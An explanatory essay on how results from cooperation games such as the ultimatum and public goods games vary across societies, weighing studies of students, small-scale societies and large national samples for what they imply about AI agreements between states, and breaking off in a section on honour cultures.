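# Cultural differences in cooperation games and what they imply for international AI agreements

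## What do cooperation games measure, and what counts as a cultural difference?

Cooperation games are experiments in which people make choices for real money under fixed rules, and each person's earnings depend on everyone's choices. Many of them set up a social dilemma, in which the best choice for the individual conflicts with the best choice for the group. The Cooperation Databank, an annotated collection of such experiments, covers six decades of work published in Chinese, English and Japanese. Researchers can run a game under the same rules in Boston and Chengdu and compare what people do.

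Governments now face similar choices about AI. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Whether an agreement like this holds will depend partly on what each side considers fair, what it considers cheating, and how it retaliates. If societies differ on these things, should that change what we expect of AI agreements between states? Little published work connects cultural differences in cooperation games to AI agreements, so we mostly have to infer what a student's choice about 20 tokens implies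 for a government's choice about weapons. How far that inference can go depends on what the games measure.

### Four games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. People mostly behave differently. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan reported in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) that proposers in industrialised populations typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and that responders often reject offers below about 30 percent. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10, for example, gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8. The closest parallel in diplomacy is a state that rejects a beneficial treaty because it finds the terms insulting.

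In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that models AI risks as games, gives the example of a defence minister negotiating with a rival over lethal autonomous weapons. If both states keep to a verifiable limit, they stay at rough parity. If one accelerates while the other holds back, the accelerating state gains a decisive edge, which is its best outcome. If both accelerate, they end up in a costly and dangerous arms race.

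The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, changes one thing. Cooperating becomes the best reply if, and only if, the other player is likely enough to cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence, gives the AI race this form: mutual restraint is worth 5 to each side, racing alone is worth 3, and holding back alone is worth 0. Take 1 as the payoff when both race (any number between 0 and 3 gives the same game), and set it beside a prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers:

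| What a player earns if | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| the player defects alone | 5 | 3 |
| both defect | 1 | 1 |
| the player cooperates alone | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in whether a player does better by cheating a cooperator or by cooperating with one. For AI, the disagreement is about how bad it would be to win a race. If the winner gets a decisive advantage at tolerable risk, the left column applies. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the right column applies because racing is dangerous even for the winner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the worry that states would desert an AI agreement to get ahead. It treats the answer as a matter of degree, arguing that an agreement is more stable the less a sudden defection raises the defector's chance of winning and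 the more the agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe.

How much a cultural difference in trust could matter depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about their own payoff defects whatever they expect the other player to do, so a difference in trust would not change their choice. In an assurance game, the same player's choice depends on what they expect, so a difference in trust could decide the outcome.

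The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player keeps tokens or puts them in a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, their 16-city study of punishment, used a version that has become something of a standard. Four players start with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. If *g* stands for a player's contribution, player *i* earns

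20 − *g<sub>i</sub>* + 0.4 × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>3</sub> + *g*<sub>4</sub>).

If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one of them keeps all 20, the pool holds 60 and pays everybody 24. The free-rider has those 24 plus the 20 tokens kept, which makes 44, and the three contributors have 24. The remaining cases follow in the same way:

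| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A contributor who switches to free-riding gains 12 tokens, whatever the others do, and each of the others loses 8. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 20. Contributors still do better than that when one of the four players free-rides, ending with 24 each, but they do worse when two free-ride, ending with 16 each.

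### What lies behind a choice

Some people contribute nothing in this game, as a purely selfish player would. A larger number show conditional cooperation, which means they cooperate more when they expect or see others cooperate more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this directly by asking 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group whose table would determine their actual contribution, so a careless or insincere entry could cost them money. The students played only once, so they could not build a reputation.

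Thirteen of the 44 students wrote zero in every row. Twenty-two planned to give more as the others gave more, though only four of these matched the others exactly and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Six more raised their contributions until the others were giving about half the endowment, then lowered them. The sample was small and came from one university, but the pattern has held up in later research. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and found that conditional cooperation was predominant, free-riding was frequent, and substantial unconditional cooperation was very rare.

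This downward shading matters because it makes contributions fall over repeated rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 Zurich students fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds in groups that changed every round, stating each time what they expected the others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions, mainly because players wanted to give a little less than others gave. The decline would have occurred even without any outright free-riders. If everyone gives four-fifths of what they saw in the previous round, an average of 10 tokens becomes 8, then 6.4, and about 1.3 by the tenth round. Gächter (2007) adds that conditional cooperators adapt to their group, so the same person may contribute in one group and shirk in another. A low average in some city may therefore reflect the groups its players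 were in as much as the players themselves.

The number of tokens a person contributes can reflect their preferences, their expectations about others, or the rules they are used to, and the number alone does not distinguish between these. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each have 20 tokens and put 5 into a shared pool. Ana is happy to match others and expects them to give 5. Ben likes to give half as much as others and expects them to give 10. Cara treats the pool like a collection at work, where people customarily give a quarter of what they have. If all three then saw convincing evidence that everyone else would contribute 20, Ana would give 20, Ben would give 10, and Cara would still give 5. Anyone designing an agreement would want to know which of them they were dealing with, because inspections and other forms of reassurance mainly change expectations.

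Researchers can separate preferences from expectations by measuring each, as Fischbacher and Gächter did. The rules people are used to are harder to isolate. Herrmann and colleagues describe social norms as widely shared views about acceptable behaviour and about which deviations people may punish. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of how behaviour, beliefs and preferences change together, distinguishes injunctive norms, which concern what others say they believe in, from descriptive norms, which concern what others are seen to do. These two kinds of norm can conflict, for example when a population endorses cooperation but practises very little of it.

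Henrich and colleagues suspect that much of what the games measure is norms, and that behavioural economists testing undergraduates may have been measuring a particular set of learned norms for dealing with money and strangers. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, a reply to that paper, suggest that results may differ because people interpret the situation differently, without any deep difference in psychology. Dividing a researcher's cash with an anonymous stranger is odd anywhere, and people may liken it to different things in their own lives. The differences are still real, because the habit of interpreting a situation one way can itself be cultural, but they are a limited basis for prediction. If two groups differ because one sees the game as a gift and the other sees it as a bargain, we can't readily infer how they would differ in a treaty negotiation,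 which both would probably see as a bargain.

### Culture, country and person

Anthropologists had counted 164 definitions of "culture" by 1952. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), who cite this count in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, find some common ground among the definitions: culture is relatively stable, consists of values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artefacts, and is shared by the members of a population. The useful parts for interpreting cooperation games are shared norms and beliefs, such as a common view of what a fair offer is or a common expectation that strangers will cheat. A difference between two groups that comes from income, or from one group misunderstanding the instructions, is not cultural in this sense, even if it looks the same in the results.

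The group that shares a culture need not be a country. Taras and colleagues argue that nationality can stand in for culture only if people have similar values within countries and different values between them. Their review of 558 studies found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. They suggest that people in the same profession or socio-economic class may be more likely to share a culture. Borders are also often a poor guide to culture for historical reasons. The British, for example, made modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. The studies in the review used questionnaires about values, so the 80 percent figure is only a guide to how behavior in cooperation games might vary.

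It is also easy to misread. A between-country share of 20 percent sounds negligible, but if values follow a bell curve it implies that two countries picked at random will have averages roughly half a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individuals within a country spread around their average). Here is what a gap of that size looks like. Imagine that people in country A contribute 10 tokens on average and people in country B contribute 12, with a standard deviation of 4 in both:

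| Contribution | Share of people in A | Share of people in B |
|---|---|---|
| under 6 tokens | 16% | 7% |
| 6 to 10 | 34% | 24% |
| 10 to 14 | 34% | 38% |
| over 14 | 16% | 31% |

The two curves overlap by 80 percent. Nearly a third of the people in A contribute more than B's average, and if one person is drawn at random from each country, the person from A has about a 36 percent chance of being the larger contributor. But if a thousand people from each country contributed to separate pools, B's pool would almost certainly be larger, by about 2,000 tokens. So a gap between averages can matter for a tax system, but it is very weak evidence about a single official in a negotiation, especially since officials are not chosen at random.

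*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) gives the overlap for other gaps as 92 percent when averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations and 69 percent when they differ by 0.8, which psychologists conventionally regard as a large effect. One of its real examples is close to the invented one. In the World Values Survey, Yemenis' average reported trust in science is half a standard deviation higher than Americans', a gap that would almost never arise by chance. Yet the two nations have 80 percent of their responses in common. With samples this large, a difference can be statistically significant even when most people in the two countries answer alike.

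### Whose choices the experiments recorded

For most of their history, the behavioural sciences could make few such comparisons because most of their participants came from one part of the world. Henrich and colleagues called these people WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cite a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68 percent of participants came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12 percent of the world's population. Experimental economics, where most cooperation games originate, was not much more diverse. Researchers study the people close at hand, and 99 percent of the lead authors in the survey worked at Western universities, where undergraduates are plentiful. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of students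 on psychology courses.

People play the ultimatum game differently across societies. Offers near an even split were at first so regular that theorists built evolutionary models to explain them as a trait of the species. Fieldwork in 23 small-scale societies then found populations that made low offers and did not reject them. Henrich and colleagues concluded that WEIRD participants are frequent outliers and a poor basis for claims about human nature, though they also expect a full accounting to show that all peoples have a great deal in common.

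The critique applies somewhat differently to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The main questions there are whether American students differ from Chinese students and whether either group resembles its compatriots. Whether American students resemble Tanzanian foragers matters little. It is hard to design a study that answers both main questions. Herrmann and colleagues recruited 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and middle-class background, so that differences in age or class would not be mistaken for differences between societies. This limited the study's coverage, since Chengdu was the only participant pool in mainland China and Boston the only one in the United States. The experiment did not test whether a gap between those two sets of undergraduates also exists between Americans and Chinese in general.

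## How much do ideas of a fair division differ between societies?

Typical offers in the ultimatum game differ by about ten percentage points at most between students in different industrialised countries. Average offers vary more between groups of people who make a living in quite different ways, from a quarter of the money to well over half. Most of the debate is about what causes this wider range and whether it has any bearing on the differences between students.

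### Students in four cities

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the classic comparison of students, reported in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*. A gap between two cities can come from a clumsy translation, a prize that buys more in one place than another, or an experimenter who makes people nervous. To control for money, they had players divide 1,000 tokens worth sums of similar purchasing power in each country, and in Pittsburgh they tried both $10 and $30. To control for the experimenter, they had their foreign colleagues run sessions in Pittsburgh too. They also ran a second game in every city, a market in which nine buyers bid for one seller's item. In all four cities, the price rose until the seller had nearly all the gains. If language or currency had distorted people's choices, we would expect some distortion in the market as well.

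Roth and colleagues had 27 to 30 pairs in each of four cities play ten rounds of the ultimatum game, changing partners every round. By the last round, the most common offer was half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, 40 to 45 percent in Tokyo, and 40 percent in Jerusalem. They concluded that the cities differed in what people thought was a reasonable offer, and little in how hard they bargained. If tougher bargaining explained the low offers in Jerusalem, responders there should also have been harder to satisfy. Instead, they accepted offers that responders in Pittsburgh often turned down, and bargains failed about equally often in all four cities.

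The experimenters did not pair players from different cities. If they had, a proposer from Jerusalem who offered 40 percent to a responder from Pittsburgh, an ordinary offer in Jerusalem, would probably have been refused more often than usual. Responders in all four cities were willing to give up money to hurt a stingy partner. Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, fitted a single model to the same data and found that responders in every country, on average, put a negative value on the proposer's earnings.

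### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who practise slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. Their most common offer was 15 percent and their average was 26 percent. Responders rejected one offer out of 21. Graduate students in Los Angeles, whom Henrich also knew personally, offered an average of 48 percent under the same procedure.

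Was this a fluke? Twelve field researchers went to fifteen societies of foragers, herders and small farmers to find out. They published a first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, in 2001, and a full account followed in 2005 from Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*. In all, 564 pairs played, once each and without knowing their partner, for at least a day's wages. Nine of the societies show the spread:

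| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | see below |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

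People did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the societies. Tsimane responders, however, acted much like people trying only to maximise their money. Nearly half of the offers they received were 30 percent of the total or less, and they accepted all of them.

The people of Lamalera hunt whales in large crews, and after a catch a designated person cuts the animal into shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sail maker and others. In the game, 63 percent of proposers offered exactly half, and most of the rest offered more. Low offers were so rare that the researcher made some up to see how responders would react, which is why the table has no figure for them.

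Among the Au and Gnau, many proposers offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers about as often as low ones. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues connect this with gift-giving in Melanesia, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and the giver may choose when and how the debt is repaid (with political support, for example). On this account, responders had reason to be wary of a generous offer from an unknown person.

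These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came to them after seeing the results, when it is easy to find a custom that fits. For example, the Aché and the Hadza both share meat, but the Aché made high offers and the Hadza made low ones. This fits with the Aché sharing freely, while the Hadza complain about sharing and sneak meat into camp after dark. A result from the Orma is better evidence because it could easily have come out otherwise. Orma players recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road, to which richer households should give more. Richer players did give more in that game, but wealth made no difference in the ultimatum game, which reminded nobody of a *harambee*. So the games at least partly measure the local rule for whatever situation people think they are in, as Baumard and Sperber suspected.

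Some of the variation between societies may come from differences between experimenters, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues concede. One researcher explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to dividing the fat of hunted animals, and the Lamalera players divided cigarettes because cash would have looked like gambling. But offers also differed between groups tested by the same researcher with the same procedure. The Achuar and the Quichua live side by side in Ecuador and intermarry, yet Achuar proposers offered 43 percent and Quichua proposers 25 percent. The researcher had paired people from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of refusal. The samples were small, about fifteen pairs each.

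An offer in the ultimatum game also mixes ideas of fairness with fear of rejection. Suppose responders in a village always accept 30 percent and accept 10 percent half the time. A proposer who offers 30 keeps 70 for certain, while one who offers 10 keeps 45 on average, so a selfish proposer who knew these odds would offer 30. Wherever researchers could calculate this selfish best offer, the actual average was higher, though in about half of these societies the margin was too uncertain to rely on. Proposers may have offered more out of kindness. They may also have been cautious, because they did not know the odds, and in most of these societies they offered just enough to be safe on a very pessimistic guess. The dictator game removes the fear of rejection because the second player cannot refuse. In that game the Orma gave 31 percent, the Tsimane 32 and the Hadza 20, which is between 60 and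 86 percent of what each had offered in the ultimatum game.

The proposer's society accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, even though the societies were chosen partly for how much they differed. By comparison, Taras and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the variation in values was between countries.

Differences between societies look even smaller across the published literature as a whole. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Responders' behavior differed between regions of the world, but proposers' did not. With one exception, the traits behind Geert Hofstede's and Ronald Inglehart's well-known classifications of national cultures did not explain the differences among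 responders.

This regional pattern is compatible with the fieldwork, since nearly all earlier experiments had used university students. It fits less well with the four cities, where offers differed, though regional averages can hide differences between cities. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that procedures also affect the results. Proposers offer a smaller share when the sum is larger, and responders are harder to satisfy when they must say in advance which offers they would accept. If the regional pattern is right, people from two places could open with similar proposals and still differ in what they would refuse.

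### Do markets explain the differences?

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues proposed two causes for the spread among their fifteen societies. One was how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating outside the family, which is a great deal for whalers and hardly at all for the Machiguenga. The other was market integration, an index that combined how much people buy and sell with the size of their settlements and the complexity of their politics. To rank the societies, the field researchers stood in a line and swapped places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. The formula that best fitted the average offers was:

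average offer (in percent) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

The Machiguenga scored 1 and 4.5, so the formula predicts an average offer of 33.6 percent, compared with an actual average of 26 percent. Lamalera scored 7 and 9, which gives a prediction of 51.6 percent, compared with an actual 57 percent. The formula correctly predicts that Lamalera's average is higher and accounts for 18 of the 31 percentage points between the two averages. Across all the societies, the two scores accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers.

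That is a strong result for social science, but it rests on about fifteen data points and on scores that the researchers assigned by judgement. Market integration also correlated at 0.91 with political complexity and 0.93 with dealing anonymously, so any of the three might explain the result. The study could not establish whether markets made people fairer or fairer people took to markets.

Another puzzle is that the people who traded most were mostly no fairer than others, though they should have been if markets teach people to deal fairly with strangers. In six societies, wage workers made offers no different from their neighbours', with the Orma as the one clear exception. Tsimane villages close to the market town offered no more than remote ones, although offers differed a good deal from village to village. The anthropologist E. A. Smith and the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi both raised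 this point in comments on the article.

In its published version, *Economic man in cross cultural perspective* replies that people copy their attitudes from those around them. If everyone in a village imitates its successful traders, the whole village's attitudes can change without its traders differing from its farmers. This could well be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory then fits the evidence whether or not neighbours differ. In reply to another critic, William Jankowiak, the paper admits that it is far from having a good explanation of why markets and high offers go together.

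A second round of fieldwork, reported in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010), dealt with some of the weaknesses. It covered fifteen populations, ten of them new, with a uniform procedure and random samples of adults. It replaced the line-up with the percentage of a household's calories that it buys, which ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana. People offered 2 to 3.4 percentage points more, depending on the game, for each additional 20 percentage points of calories bought, after adjustment for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

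In the dictator game, the correlation between a population's market integration and its average offer was 0.72. With so few populations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to nearly 1. The two New Guinea populations again gave more than their market integration would predict, and excluding one of them, the Au, raised the correlation to 0.84.

Followers of Islam or Christianity also made higher offers, by about 10 points in the ultimatum game. That finding is weak, because 89 percent of the sample followed one of the two religions and the effect disappeared after adjusting for differences between continents. The evidence for an effect of community size was stronger. In villages of 50 people the typical responder would accept any offer, while in communities of 5,000 the typical responder would reject anything below half. The proposed explanation is that gossip is enough to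 enforce norms in a small community but not in a large one, where somebody has to give something up to enforce them.

Even in this study, market integration predicted a population's average offer much better than an individual's offer. It accounted for 52 percent of the variation between populations in offers in the dictator game, but all the measured variables together accounted for only 10 percent of the variation between individuals.

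The best evidence so far that markets are a cause is historical. Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz, whose work Lewis (2025) summarises in *Crossing Culture*, studied American counties between 1850 and 1920, when railways and growing populations gave some of them better access to markets for reasons that had little to do with local attitudes. Trust in people in general rose in those counties, and cooperation shifted away from kin. Migrants to more market-integrated places changed quickly, which suggests that markets change individuals, not just whole communities over generations. However, Posch and Raz measured trust and tolerance, not behaviour in the ultimatum game.

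Even if the market explanation is right, it is little help in understanding relations between the United States and China. City dwellers in both countries buy nearly all their food, so they would all score at the top of the 2010 measure, and any differences between the two groups must have another cause.

### How children pick up the local norm

The reply to Smith and Yamagishi depends on people learning fairness from those around them, and studies of children support this. In a study of eight societies led by Bailey House and Joan Silk, players of a dictator game chose between a generous option and a selfish one. The study found that adults' behaviour followed what other members of their society judged to be correct. According to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019), children in different societies begin to adopt the norms of the adults around them at a similar stage of development.

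In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador. They separately asked other children and adults in each society what a person ought to do. Younger children tended to act in their own interest, and Boston College, where part of the team works, reports that older children's behaviour came closer to local norms. The sample included only about nine children per year of age in each society, so the study gives stronger evidence for the general trend than for the age at which behaviour changes in any one society.

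This learning takes a long time. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues note that in American experiments with money, children start making fair offers before they start punishing unfair ones, and reach adult levels of both only at about 22. Many of the students in the four cities were therefore barely past that age. The studies of children test whether they absorb the norms, but not whether markets shaped those norms.

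### Merit, luck and unequal shares

In the standard ultimatum game, neither player has done anything to deserve the money, so an equal split is an obvious benchmark. It is less obvious in most real divisions, because one side has worked harder, arrived first or had better luck. When experimenters had American students compete in a trivia quiz for the right to propose, the winners offered less than proposers usually do, and responders accepted the lower offers.

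Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries which inequalities they accept. Participants decided on bonuses for real workers on an online labour platform. Sometimes a worker had come out ahead by doing better work, and sometimes by winning a lottery. The authors sort people's answers into three views of fairness:

| View | One worker did better work | One worker won a lottery |
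|---|---|---|
| Meritocratic | The gap is fair | The gap is unfair |
| Libertarian | The gap is fair | The gap is fair |
| Egalitarian | The gap is unfair | The gap is unfair |

Almost everywhere, people cared much more about the source of inequality than about the cost of reducing it. Countries disagreed mainly about inequality caused by luck. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, while the other two views have substantial support in many countries. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance, according to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release for the study's publication in September 2026. Almås describes the meritocratic countries as richer, more equal, more democratic and more individualistic. Those traits tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of them matters, and she says her team still has to examine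 the role of religion.

The participants were judging how other people's money should be divided, so the study measures what people approve of, which may differ from what they would accept at their own expense. It is still much better evidence about large modern countries than the fieldwork with foragers and herders, because it is larger and covers China directly. It also points to a kind of disagreement that the ultimatum game tends to miss. Two sides can both want a fair division but disagree about whether an advantage that one of them gained by luck, such as an early lead in a technology, entitles it to a larger share.

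## How much does willingness to cooperate with strangers differ?

The ultimatum game shows how people think money should be divided. It shows less about impersonal cooperation, which is the willingness to give up money to benefit strangers. The two largest studies of impersonal cooperation reach opposite conclusions. In one, national cooperation rates range from 28 to 92 percent, while in the other, societies hardly differ once the researchers allow for differences between experiments. This is probably because countries do differ in how they play any one game, but a country with a high cooperation rate in one game may have an ordinary rate in another.

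### One game in 125 countries

For *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) gave the same choice to 50,339 people in 125 countries, which together hold 92 percent of the world's adults. They used the Gallup World Poll, which interviews a broadly representative sample in each country. Each participant had an anonymous partner from the same country and chose to take either $100 or $70. If both partners took $70, the researchers would give $400 to a charity that fights global warming. They adjusted the amounts for purchasing power in each country.

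| | Partner takes $70 | Partner takes $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **You take $70** | You get $70 and the charity gets $400 | You get $70 and the charity gets nothing |
| **You take $100** | You get $100 and the charity gets nothing | You get $100 and the charity gets nothing |

A player who cares only about their own money takes the $100. A player who cares about the climate has a harder choice, because giving up $30 achieves nothing unless the partner does the same. Suppose the donation is worth *v* dollars to a player, who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

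*p* × *v* > 30.

Someone who values the donation at $60 should cooperate if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate, so for that person this is an assurance game. Someone who values it at $25 should take the $100 whatever the partner does. Defecting harms the people elsewhere whom the donation would have helped, rather than reducing the other player's earnings as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

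Worldwide, 69 percent of people took the $70. Most people did so in 121 of the 125 countries. The lowest rate was 28 percent, in Egypt, and the highest were 91 to 92 percent, in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. These are the averages by region, with each country weighted by its population:

| Region | Countries | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 2 | 86% |
| Western Europe | 22 | 83% |
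| North America | 2 | 81% |
| South America | 19 | 79% |
| Eastern Europe | 22 | 75% |
| South and East Asia | 21 | 66% |
| North Africa and Middle East | 12 | 62% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 56% |

A donation requires both people to cooperate, so donation rates differ between countries even more than cooperation rates do. Two people drawn at random would trigger the donation 84 percent of the time in the most cooperative country and 8 percent of the time in Egypt.

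The national rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about four times what sampling error alone would produce. But people within a country differ much more than countries do. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, individual choices have a variance of about 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21, while national rates have a variance of about 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014. So country accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variation in choices. The equivalent figure for ultimatum offers in the fifteen small-scale societies was 12 percent.

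### 1,506 studies put together

In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022) combined 1,506 existing studies of social dilemmas from 70 societies rather than running a new experiment. Before analysing the data, they registered 17 hypotheses about why some societies might cooperate more than others. Their hypotheses concerned factors such as the rule of law, belief in a God who punishes, trust, collectivism, and how easily people can form new relationships.

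Spadaro and colleagues found that cooperation varied very little between societies after they controlled for 10 characteristics of the experiments. Neither the hypothesised factors nor sorting the societies into cultural groups explained the remaining variation. They repeated the analysis within the United States, using 514 studies from 41 states, and reached the same conclusion. They suggest that earlier research may have exaggerated how much modern societies differ.

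Andre and colleagues checked whether the two studies at least rank countries similarly. For the 65 countries in both, the correlation is close to zero, so a country's rank in one study is almost no help in predicting its rank in the other.

### Why do they disagree?

Andre and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in method. About 85 percent of the studies in the meta-analysis used students, and 80 percent used Western samples. The experiments, which date back to 1958, also differed in group size, in whether players could talk to or punish each other, in how they were paid and in who moved first. Critics of the 125-country study could reply that its method was unusual too, because it used a climate charity, mixed phone and face-to-face interviews, and put no money at stake in some countries.

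The use of students in experiments is probably not the main reason for the mismatch. Andre and colleagues recalculated their national rates using only people under about 35 who had finished secondary school, who are closer to the usual participants in experiments. The correlation with the meta-analysis was still zero. This check is imperfect because the restricted samples are small and finishing school is not the same as attending university. The same restriction did raise the correlation with the student experiments that Herrmann and colleagues ran under one set of rules, from about 0.4 to about 0.5, but that comparison is rough because the two studies share only 13 countries.

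The charity is a more serious worry, because someone who cares little about global warming, or doubts that a donation would help, has no reason to give up $30, however generous they are to their neighbours. Countries where more people think their compatriots should fight global warming do have higher cooperation rates, but this accounts for only 14 percent of the variation between countries. Other doubts about the charity, such as whether it would really get the money, could also affect cooperation rates.

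However, the charity cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports a prisoner's dilemma played by 18,411 people, mainly to measure how far they favour their compatriots. In that game, the money a cooperator gives up benefits the other player, and no charity is involved. Yet the national cooperation rates do not correlate with those in the meta-analysis either.

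The same comparison makes it unlikely that interview methods explain the disagreement, because everyone in the prisoner's dilemma took part online. Interview methods could still distort the gaps between countries in the climate game. Gallup mostly phoned people in rich countries and visited them in poor ones, so any effect of the method would look like an effect of wealth. For example, Swedes, Icelanders and Taiwanese answered by phone, while Egyptians answered in person. The true gap could be wider than the measured one, because people may be keener to look generous in front of a visitor, or narrower, because they may be slower to believe a visitor who promises them money. About 19 percent of the people Gallup interviewed declined to take part in the experiment, and they may have been less trusting than those who played.

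In 11 countries, including Japan, law or logistics ruled out payment, so participants only imagined the decision. None of the four countries at the extremes is among them. The stakes were also very low in the other 114 countries. The researchers were to pay one participant in ten in a single country, chosen at random, which turned out to be Togo. Each participant therefore had a 1 in 1,140 chance of being paid, and giving up $30 cost less than three cents on average. These low stakes may partly explain why the global rate is so high, but they don't explain why most Egyptians declined to give up the money.

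The remaining explanation is the way the meta-analysis combines its studies, and there are two accounts of its effect. On the first, combining the studies hides real differences between countries. Suppose experimenters mostly use groups of four in one country and pairs in another. If people in the first country contribute less, a statistical model may attribute the gap to group size, even if some of it comes from differences between the populations. Estimates for countries with few studies are also unreliable. If four-fifths of the studies used Western samples, only about 300 are left for the rest of the world, spread over many societies and several decades.

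On the second account, the meta-analysis's finding is correct. No single game is neutral. A question about global warming may appeal more to people in one country than in another, and a different game may have the opposite effect. If a country's cooperation rate were 10 points above average in half of all games and 10 points below in the other half, any one experiment would make the country look unusual, but an average over many experiments would correctly show that it isn't especially cooperative or uncooperative.

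Comparing studies that each used a single game can help judge between these accounts. If countries had a stable general level of cooperation, the climate game and the prisoner's dilemma should rank them similarly. Across 42 countries, however, the correlation is only about 0.3, so each set of rates accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. Both experiments had roughly 400 people per country, so sampling error is probably not enough to explain such a weak match. There seems to be some general tendency that the meta-analysis missed, but most of the variation between countries in these experiments is specific to the game.

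### Honour, and a different result for Egypt

*Honour, Competition and Cooperation across 13 Societies* (Jin, Romano and colleagues, 2025) studied cultures of honour, in which a person's worth depends heavily on reputation. Such cultures tend to arise where institutions are weak and a reputation for toughness deters people who might otherwise take advantage. One might expect people in these societies to be difficult partners. The researchers recruited 3,371 people online, mostly from around the Mediterranean, and had each play six rounds of two different games with people from their own society.

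In the contest game, players could spend money to try to seize whatever their opponent had not spent. In the cooperation game, a version of the public goods game with fixed targets, two players paid into a pot. If the pot reached 12 units, each player received 10, and if it reached 16, each received 15. If it held less than 12, they received nothing and lost what they had paid in.

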